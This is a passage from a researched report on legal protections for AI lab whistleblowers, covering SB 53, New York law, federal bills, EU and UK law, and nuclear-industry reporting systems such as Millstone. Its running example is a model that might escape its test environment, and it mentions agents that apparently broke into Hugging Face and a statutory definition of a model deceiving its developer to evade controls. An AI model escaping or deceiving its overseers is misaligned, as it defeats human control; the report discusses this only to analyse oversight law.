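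Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted. A survey of current employees misses many of those who lost their jobs, while a study of known whistleblowers misses most people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem. The figures also combine very different harms. The Initiative's surveys, for example, count being ignored by colleagues, which is much less serious than dismissal. All the figures rely on the employee's own view of why something happened, so someone who got a bad review for bad work may sincerely report it as retaliation. The rise from 44% to 79% in three years is too steep for either number to be a reliable forecast.

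Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran examined what predicts retaliation in *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), a meta-analysis of 26 samples covering 18,781 people. They concluded that features of the workplace predicted retaliation better than features of the whistleblower, though they did not estimate how common it is. This suggests that how a lab's managers treated the last person who objected is a better indicator of an employee's risk than her own reputation or seniority. They also found that the usual explanations for whistleblowing fitted people's stated intentions better than their actual behavior. A survey in which most lab staff said they would report a dangerous model would therefore be a poor guide to how many would do so.

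None of these samples closely resembles the staff of a frontier lab. Lab employees are richer than most workers and can find new jobs more easily, so dismissal may hurt their influence much more than their income. But their field is small, and many of their friends may work for the company they have criticised, so even those with plenty of savings may care a great deal about what former colleagues think of them. Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" that would discredit the three.

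The named signers of the 2024 Right to Warn letter seem to have done fairly well. AIWI reports that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and Neel Nanda kept his job. AIWI could not establish where Ramana Kumar or Carroll Wainwright now works, which may only mean that they value their privacy. But the named signers had revealed no secrets, and most had already left the companies they criticised.

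A dismissal for mishandling information could make it harder to get hired at another lab, since every lab worries about leaks. After his dismissal, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that soon managed more than a billion dollars, so he no longer needed a lab to trust him with its secrets. But Balesni, Korbak and Wang may want to do safety research that depends on seeing unreleased models. Any lab that considers hiring them will have to decide whether to believe OpenAI's account, and the lab will know little more than the public does unless OpenAI releases more evidence.

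## What the law protects in the United States and Europe

A court could settle some of these disputes, but an at-will employee needs a law to sue under. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether a warning about AI qualifies depends on its subject and who receives it, and the rules vary by state and country.

Suppose a safety researcher at a San Francisco lab reasonably believes that a new model could escape from its test environment. The company breaks no statute by running the test, but it fires her for telling her manager, a regulator or a newspaper about the risk. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine a similar case, in which an employee foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have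 protected her.

### Federal law

Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. Wilson and colleagues list laws for aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining, but none for AI. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. A government scientist who tested a lab's model and warned of such a danger would therefore have protection that the lab's own researchers lack.

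Some lab staff can use financial law instead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Act covers staff at Alphabet and Meta, which are both listed, and has covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private. Its employees can use the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this law protects only people who have reported to the Commission itself.

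Like the Commission's rule on confidentiality agreements, these laws cover a danger only if the company has misled investors about it. Suppose Anthropic had assured investors that its test environments reliably contained its models, and the employee had logs showing that managers knew this was false. Sarbanes-Oxley would probably protect a report to her manager or to the Commission. It would not protect her if she reported only that the model might escape.

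She also has to think about trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets employees reveal them in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, though not to a competitor or a newspaper. But this immunity covers only reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law, so someone who reports a lawful danger can't be sure of having it. Wilson and colleagues point out that the finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if the testing method is. The researcher would be safer describing the danger without handing over the design of the test environment, at least until a lawyer has advised her.

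No US federal law clearly protects an AI lab employee who goes to a newspaper. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions, sometimes including when they talk to reporters, but it probably doesn't cover a warning that a model might harm people outside the company.

### California's general law

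Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects whistleblowers in every industry. It covers an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a breach of a federal, state or local law. As Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff, she may tell a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She is protected even if reporting such things is part of her job. Otherwise, a company could argue that a safety researcher was only doing her ordinary work.

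Section 1102.5 does not help the researcher in the example, because she doesn't suspect a breach of the law. Devin Kim, one of xAI's early engineers, is trying to get round this problem in a lawsuit against the company. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says he had repeatedly warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately comment.

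Kim treats a warning of danger as a warning of future crime. The researcher could try to argue similarly that an escaped model would break into other people's computers. But hacking laws generally require intent, and a company that merely ran a careless test would not have intended the break-in. A court might also find the crime too remote from what she reported.

### SB 53

California has partly closed this gap. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. That month, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed the computing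 threshold. Three days later, Kodama and Chen treated Google and Anthropic as subject to California's rules too. An employee may need inside knowledge to tell whether the law applies to her employer.

California's AI whistleblower law protects reports of catastrophic risk only when they come from a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights that causes injury or loss of property. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

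The researcher studies whether models can escape, so she is probably covered. An engineer who works on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did, may not be. LawAI thinks a broad reading might cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, since those people help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow one might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, an employee near the edge of the definition who reports a concern risks her job without knowing whether the law covers her.

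She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

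- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

An escape fits the last of these, but the researcher must also expect it to do enormous damage. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face apparently did not do nearly that much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it triggered none of the law's duties to disclose incidents, which use much the same definitions. A researcher who had predicted exactly what happened, and nothing worse, would probably have had no protection under SB 53, but she probably would have been protected if she had reasonably believed that the same agents might disable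 a hospital network. The law therefore gives her a reason to describe the worst harm she can honestly defend, even if a smaller harm seems much more likely.

LawAI complains that the threshold is hard to calculate and will discourage people from reporting. A risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify, and hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened separately over several months. The law also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. But an employee doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, and the law protects a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong. This standard suits someone who fears a one-in-ten chance of disaster much better than a rule requiring proof would.

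If she meets these conditions, she may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, such as her manager, or another covered employee with authority to look into the problem, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so a private meeting with a senator could be riskier than a call to the attorney general's hotline. Newspapers and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, even when the danger is imminent. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as covering employees who "warn the public", but that description is not a safe guide to whether an employee can call a reporter.

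The attorney general may be able to do little about a report, even when the employee had a legal right to make it. LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks. The researcher could follow every rule and keep her job, and the test could still go ahead.

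### The anonymous channel and the courts

SB 53 also requires the larger companies to let covered employees report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadlines for safety concerns, so an employee who wants monthly updates would do well to say she is reporting under SB 53.

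LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to find out who made an anonymous report, which may be easy if only a few people can use the reporting channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but to have a retaliation claim she needs reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter standard. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim if the company identifies and dismisses her.

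The rules on evidence are much more favourable to employees. An employee only has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps her if the company enforces its rules selectively, because it would need convincing evidence that it dismisses people for breaches like hers.

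A covered employee can also ask a court to order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

The fine is much weaker. California's labour commissioner can impose up to $10,000 for a violation of the whistleblower rules, which is 0.002% of the smallest revenue a "large" developer can have. Breaking other parts of SB 53 can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. LawAI thinks the employee's own lawsuit is more likely to deter companies, and her losses could be substantial at companies that pay people largely in shares.

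### The late amendments

According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final text leaves out contractors, whom labs often use to attack models in search of flaws, and the staff of outside evaluators. Unlike European law, it also leaves out whistleblowers' relatives. The omission of relatives matters because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, and a company could punish one for what the other reported.

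There is a case for limiting the law to safety staff. LawAI accepts that they are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. But a company that kept its safety team away from an alarming project would also keep away the people with the clearest right to report it. Still, calling the protection an "illusion" goes too far, since the researcher in the example had almost none before.

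Employees outside the definition can still report a suspected breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5, which covers any employee in California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it forbids them to make materially false statements about such risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an independent team will inspect every test environment, and the researcher learns that nobody inspected this one. She could report the missing inspection without having to show that more than 50 people might be hurt, and so could a pretraining engineer.

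This makes the wording of a company's framework unusually important to its staff, because a vague promise gives them very little to report compared with a specific one. Companies therefore also have a reason to promise less, although the law requires them to cover certain topics.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. OpenAI had once opposed the law, and it was the first major lab to call for changes to it. The request did not concern whistleblowers, but if California agreed, a company that failed to do this monitoring would be breaking the law. The researcher could then report that failure under section 1102.5,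 regardless of how many people she thought the model might harm.

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower rules appears to have become public by early December 2026. Kim's claim relies on older California law, because xAI dismissed him before SB 53 took effect. The absence of lawsuits is hard to interpret, since employees may have used the hotline or the internal channel without anyone outside knowing. Without a lawsuit, no judge has yet ruled on who counts as a covered employee.

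### New York

The researcher would be better off in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no law has been broken. LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. She could tell her manager or a public body (the term includes members of Congress). Before going to a public body, she would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, unless she reasonably feared, for example, that this would lead to evidence being destroyed. The law does not protect reports to newspapers.

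New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as broadly similar to SB 53 but stricter in places, allowing 72 hours to report an incident where California usually allows 15 days. Section 740 already protects reports of suspected breaches of the law, so the new duties will give employees in New York more breaches they can report with protection, whatever the RAISE Act provides for whistleblowers.

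Two researchers at the same lab could therefore have the same fear and evidence, but the one in Manhattan would have fairly clear protection, while the protection of the one in San Francisco would depend on her job description and the size of the disaster she expects.

### Bills in Congress

A federal law could remove this difference. The leading proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025. Bullock and Arnold count three Democratic and three Republican senators behind it in all. The bill would protect current and former employees who report a violation of law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that could let a foreign state or someone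 else steal a model. Employees could report inside the company or to the government, including Congress, according to Sen. Coons' office (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

The bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" is nearly the same as SB 53's, but the bill does not also require a catastrophe. Courts have already interpreted the phrase in cases about government employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back the following year.

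By that standard, the researcher would have a much better case if her logs showed that the model had got past one of two barriers last week and that a larger test was due to start on Monday than if she argued only that AI companies will eventually lose control of something. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill probably would not protect "highly speculative" fears. Many public warnings from lab staff are closer to that general argument than to evidence like her logs.

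The words "failure to appropriately respond" could also exclude the researcher's first conversation with her manager. If she is the first person to notice the problem, the company has not yet failed to respond to it. A court might well protect that conversation anyway, since the bill is meant to encourage internal reports, but with clearer wording she would not have to argue the point.

The bill uses the same test as the law on government employees, but it limits whom employees can tell and still be protected. Chambers could win after speaking to a newspaper, whereas a lab employee who did the same would have no protection. Bullock and Arnold defend this limit as a sensible way to protect trade secrets.

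An employee punished for reporting a danger could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The company could not make her sign these rights away. It also could not hold her to an agreement, signed before the dispute, to take such claims to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court, usually out of public view. Evidence from a public trial could also help other employees by showing them how the company had treated her.

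More than 20 public interest groups support the bill, according to *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a summary by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers. Bullock and Arnold argue that the bill would burden companies very little, because it requires no licence, test or paperwork, and a company could comply simply by not retaliating. They add that even some libertarian-minded commentators who usually worry about holding back innovation had welcomed whistleblower bills like SB 53.

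That slightly understates the burden on companies. A manager can't always tell which worries are "specific" enough to be protected, so dismissing a weak researcher soon after she has raised one could lead to a lawsuit, even if the worry played no part in the decision. The company could win by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway, but only after expensive litigation. Every whistleblower law has this problem. The burden seems modest if the law brings out even a few serious dangers, though small companies would feel it more than OpenAI would.

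Other critics want the bill to go further. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the bill could leave out evaluators under contract to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law. Because of the second gap, an employee who told a federal official that her company had violated SB 53 by breaking its published safety framework might have to rely on California law for protection.

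In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, and they preferred the amendment's text because it also covers contractors.

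By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, as Cooper and Burke (2026) describe in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The amendment therefore probably still needed a vote in the full Senate or a place in the compromise that the two chambers negotiate. If it gets neither, lab employees will have to wait for another bill.

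A much larger proposal came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers and set rules on transparency and independent audits. Sayidali and colleagues welcomed it, but with more reservations than they had about Grassley's bill. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which reports one safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

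Under such a bargain, a whistleblower could lose state rights that are stronger than the federal ones replacing them. If Congress overrode the part of SB 53 that makes safety frameworks binding, for example, breaking a safety promise might no longer be illegal. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, but it might no longer protect her for reporting the broken promise. Whether she was better protected overall would depend on how broadly judges read the new federal law.

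A Senate draft that became public in September could have a similar effect. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under a federal duty of care, the careless test in the example might be illegal, and section 1102.5 would then protect the researcher who reported it. Such a duty could therefore help whistleblowers more than a law written specifically for them. In mid-September, though, Congress had no timetable for voting on any of its leading AI bills, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

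### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, passed in 2019, covers more people than any of these American laws. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, trainees and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. It applies to breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. But Kodama and Chen explain that it gives enforceable protection only to people with contracts under EU law, so a lab's researcher in San Francisco can't rely on it even though her colleague in Dublin can.

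Like section 1102.5, the Directive protects reports about breaches of the law, but not reports about danger alone. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored good evidence of a possible escape might be breaking it. Most of the large labs have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks they must manage. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions that a breach is very likely to happen.

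It is unclear how early in a model's development the AI Act starts to apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so a company could argue that a model still in its test environment is exempt. The researcher could reply that the Code expects signatories to manage risks during development too, but she would be relying on a disputed reading of a new law.

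An employee with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach can report it to her company or go straight to an authority. Once she shows that she made the report and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. This is even more favourable to her than SB 53, which first requires her to show that the report contributed to her dismissal.

The Directive also protects some people who go to a newspaper, which none of the American laws above does for lab staff. A person qualifies if she has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also skip the authorities if reporting to them would probably lead to retaliation,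 or if they are unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. An escaped model that could copy itself to other computers seems a plausible example of irreversible damage, but a judge would decide months later whether it qualified, perhaps after no harm had occurred.

The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on these models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The researcher in San Francisco can use it, but the Directive would not stop her employer from dismissing her if it found out. The Code of Practice may protect her a little more. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta, promise not to retaliate against "any person publishing or providing information" to competent authorities about serious risks from their models. The promise isn't limited to staff in Europe, but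 the companies made it to regulators, and an American employee probably couldn't sue over it. It would also be unwise to rely on the word "publishing" to cover disclosures to newspapers, because the sentence goes on to refer to authorities.

In the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the researcher would not have to identify a breach. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that their information tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". She can tell her employer, or an official on a government list whose remit covers the subject. The list includes members of Parliament but was not designed with frontier AI in mind. She can go to a newspaper only if she believes that what she says is substantially true, is not acting for personal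 gain, and is behaving reasonably in the circumstances. She must also normally have raised the matter with her employer or a listed official already, or reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up if she does. The rules are looser for an exceptionally serious danger. A British appeal tribunal has read "likely" here to mean more probable than not, which might seem to exclude a one-in-ten chance of escape, though she could answer that a one-in-ten chance of disaster already endangers people.

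The table shows her position if she worked where each law applied.

| Law | She tells her manager | She tells a regulator | She tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, listed companies | Only if she suspects fraud | Only if she suspects fraud | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | Only if she suspects a breach of law | Only if she suspects a breach of law | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if her job and the feared harm qualify | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
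| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after telling her employer | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Probably | Probably | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | If she suspects a breach of the AI Act | If she suspects a breach of the AI Act | In limited circumstances |
| UK, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes | Yes, if the official is on the list | In limited circumstances |

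### What the law cannot restore

Even the strongest of these laws mainly protects an employee's job and finances. Kim sued about nine months after xAI dismissed him. At a lab that replaces its models every few months, an employee who won her job back after that long would return to different models and probably a different test environment, and the decision she had tried to influence would be long past. An early court order under SB 53 could prevent some of this by keeping her in her job, so it may matter more than an award of double back pay to someone who cares about influence.

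But a judge can't easily supervise which meetings she attends, and can't make colleagues confide in her. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A manager might stop asking for her opinion before a release, or settle the difficult questions in a conversation she never hears about. Excluding her because she reported a danger can be illegal, but she can't prove it if she doesn't know it happened.

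Better legal protection should help employees who keep quiet to protect their income more than it helps those who keep quiet to stay influential. The second group needs secrecy more than compensation, because managers can't stop trusting someone over a report they don't know she made. California's law is weak on secrecy. According to LawAI, it doesn't guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to employees who use its channels to report to state officials. Under the European Directive, by contrast, authorities must generally keep a whistleblower's identity secret unless she agrees to its release.

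None of these laws requires a company to take an employee's advice. SB 53 comes closest to giving employees a say, because it requires companies to show their directors anonymous reports every quarter. The directors can still approve a test after reading an employee's warning about it.

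## How nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight handle safety reports

A regulator that controls a company's licence can do more for a worried employee than a law that only protects her job. In October 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) barred the owner of three closed reactors in Connecticut from restarting any of them until the company had a plan for handling its workers' safety concerns. David Robinson wants AI labs to work as carefully as nuclear plants. The nuclear industry has an unusually thorough system for getting staff to report danger, but the engineer who did most to expose the problems in Connecticut still had to find another career.

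### The rules at nuclear plants

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act lets a nuclear worker who suffers retaliation complain to the Department of Labor, which can order her employer to reinstate her and pay her lost wages and damages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also fine the company, or suspend or revoke its licence, under its own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, as it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). An employer may still dismiss someone who has reported a danger if it has a legitimate reason unrelated to the report.

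These rules mainly protect reports of possible violations, as California's general whistleblower law does. That limit matters much less at a nuclear plant, because the NRC regulates so much of what happens there and requires owners to find and correct conditions that could affect safety. An engineer who says her managers are ignoring a serious defect is therefore usually reporting a possible violation too.

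Most plants also run an employee concerns programme, an office outside the normal chain of command that investigates workers' reports. In May 1996 the NRC issued a policy statement asking companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". Under this policy, which is not binding, workers should feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC, and managers should review those concerns promptly and tell workers the result.

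The NRC needs employees' safety reports. One of its officials told a group of whistleblowers' lawyers that its inspectors "can only observe a fraction" of what companies do, and would never know as much as the industry's employees. Companies also have a reason to treat reports well. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, observed in 1997 that a utility's response to its workers' concerns affects how much regulators trust it when it faces another allegation.

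### Millstone

George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which owned the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In March 1992 he was ordering a part for the used-fuel pool's cooling system at Unit 1 and needed to know how much heat the pool had to handle. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, the plant's safety report did not contain the figure. He realised the plant was putting nearly three times as much heat into the pool as anyone had analysed it for.

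The safety studies assumed that workers would move only some of the reactor's fuel into the pool during refuelling. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, reports that workers routinely moved all of it, and often started before the fuel had cooled for the 150 hours the licence required. Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* says these shortcuts saved about two weeks of downtime, which cost $500,000 a day.

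Galatis described the problem in a memo in June 1992. The company took no action on it for three months, until he filed an internal violation notice and a colleague, George Betancourt, wrote in support. Eric DeBarba, a vice-president at Northeast, told Time that Galatis's calculations were too conservative and that the two sides had "legitimate professional differences of opinion". A lab's managers could say the same to a worried researcher. But Galatis could point to numbers in the plant's licence and safety study, so an outsider could see that the plant was breaking its own limits without first having to judge how dangerous that was.

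He took his concerns to the NRC in 1994. He later learned from company files that the agency's inspectors had known about the practice since at least 1987. An NRC investigator then discussed his allegations with the company, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called "inadvertent". Time also reports that Betancourt had to listen to a personnel officer go through the company's termination policies within a week of giving evidence to an NRC inspector. The officer called Betancourt's account of the meeting "slanted".

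Nobody fired Galatis, but colleagues left the table when he sat down to lunch and went silent when he entered a meeting. Some spread a rumour that he was an alcoholic, and his performance reviews got worse. In 1996 he left with a severance agreement, and he later trained for the ministry. Section 211 might have helped him contest a bad review, but not the shunning.

Galatis did get results. He petitioned the NRC in August 1995 to suspend Millstone's licence, and *Time* put him on its cover the following March. All three reactors shut down in early 1996, and repairs cost at least $1 billion. Unit 1 never reopened. When the NRC checked refuelling at other plants, it found that nine sites, with 15 reactors, had to change their practices or licence terms. Few of the AI disclosures so far have led to anything so concrete. But it took Galatis four years, and the regulator acted decisively only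 after he had gone public.

### What the regulator required afterwards

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) followed a review of ten years of complaints at the Millstone nuclear plant. Workers had been taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the commission, which suggested that the company's own programme was not resolving them. Since 1991, the company's internal studies had found that managers tended to punish people who raised concerns. The commission had already cited the company for violations, with little effect.

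Before restarting any reactor, the company had to begin carrying out a plan to resolve workers' concerns and prevent retaliation. It also had to hire an outside group, approved by the NRC, to check its progress. The order set these terms for the group:

- it had free access to the site, and none of its members could have worked on the activities they were overseeing;
- it reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least once a quarter;
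- the company had to respond to every recommendation; and
- if a worker would not take a safety concern to the company or the NRC, the group had to pass it to the NRC and limit who learned the worker's name.

The order gave Millstone's owner no right to redact the group's findings, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can redact those of their embedded evaluators. The fourth term also made it clear that workers could approach the outside group unprompted. Whether employees can do the same at AI labs is still an open question.

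Travers (1999) reports in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* that the company then hired Little Harbor Consultants under a contract that barred the firm from working for it for a year after the oversight ended. This restriction was meant to keep the consultants from writing flattering reports to win more work. NRC staff visited about every three weeks. Employee surveys stayed positive, and fewer workers took complaints to the agency. In January 1999 Travers, the NRC's most senior staff official, recommended ending the oversight, and the agency did so in March.

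However, a possible case of retaliation arose in the summer of 1997, while the consultants were at work. Travers also did not object to dropping the one-year ban so that the company could keep hiring them. Still, Millstone suggests that outsiders can help repair a workplace where people are afraid to report, at least when the owner can't run its reactors until the outsiders are satisfied.

### How often the NRC upholds a complaint

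The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, seven fewer than the year before, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Over five years, it upheld about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other uses of nuclear materials. For 2024 alone, the figures were 18% and 39%, though some cases were still open.

Even with detailed rules and inspectors at every plant, roughly four in five concerns about reactors are mistaken or cannot be confirmed. An AI regulator should probably expect at least as high a share of unconfirmed warnings, and these would not show that lab staff were raising alarms without good reason.

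Complaints of retaliation fare worse. Only 41% of those about reactors in 2024 gave enough facts to justify an investigation. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had upheld none of the 2024 complaints, though most of those worth investigating were still open. Of those it had closed, workers had withdrawn 83%. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts 23 new retaliation investigations, up from 11 in 2021. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents nuclear companies, points out in *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) that the average before the pandemic was 40, and that the office has stopped publishing how many investigations upheld the allegations. That figure would help workers decide whether to complain.

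The NRC also uses the number of complaints as a warning sign. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida, workers and other on-site sources made 20 allegations in 2024, compared with 4 in 2023 and a national median of 3. NRC staff interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The NRC did not uphold any individual retaliation complaints from the plant, so employees can be discouraged from speaking up even when none of them can prove retaliation.

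NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) shows that on-site allegations at St. Lucie fell to three in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026. The fall could mean that managers had improved or that workers had given up on reporting. Inspectors who interviewed 29 people there in March 2025 found no new problems, which favours the first explanation. AI labs could publish similar figures, as AIWI has asked them to, but interpreting them would still require interviewing staff.

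### A weaker nuclear regulator

These protections depend on the agency that enforces them. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that President Trump fired one of the NRC's commissioners, that the White House now reviews its draft rules, and that the agency lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year. Three serving officials said it was no longer independent. The administration says its changes will cut red tape and help companies build reactors faster. In March 2026 the agency approved an overhaul that cuts annual direct inspection hours by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Fewer inspections make workers' reports more important, but workers have less reason to report to an agency they think politicians control.

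The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still acts on employees' behalf. In 2026 it sent the nuclear company Holtec a "chilling effect letter", its formal warning to a company whose staff are reluctant to raise concerns (NRC, 2026).

The NRC also has a procedure for handling disagreement among its own staff, and AI labs could copy it. An employee can object formally to a position that is still under review, or file a "differing professional opinion" against one the agency has already adopted. Employees use the procedure about ten times a year at most. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency used to allow 135 working days to handle a differing professional opinion and often took longer. It now aims for 11 to 21, and assigns staff who work on nothing else until they finish.

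A researcher who wants to challenge a release would need an answer about that quickly. The procedure would also separate dissent from misconduct, so she would not have to accuse anyone. But a short deadline makes it easy for managers to dismiss a difficult objection that deserves months of work, and critics of the NRC may reasonably worry about that.

### How pilots report danger in confidence

Galatis's managers knew who he was from the start. American pilots can report a danger without their managers ever finding out.

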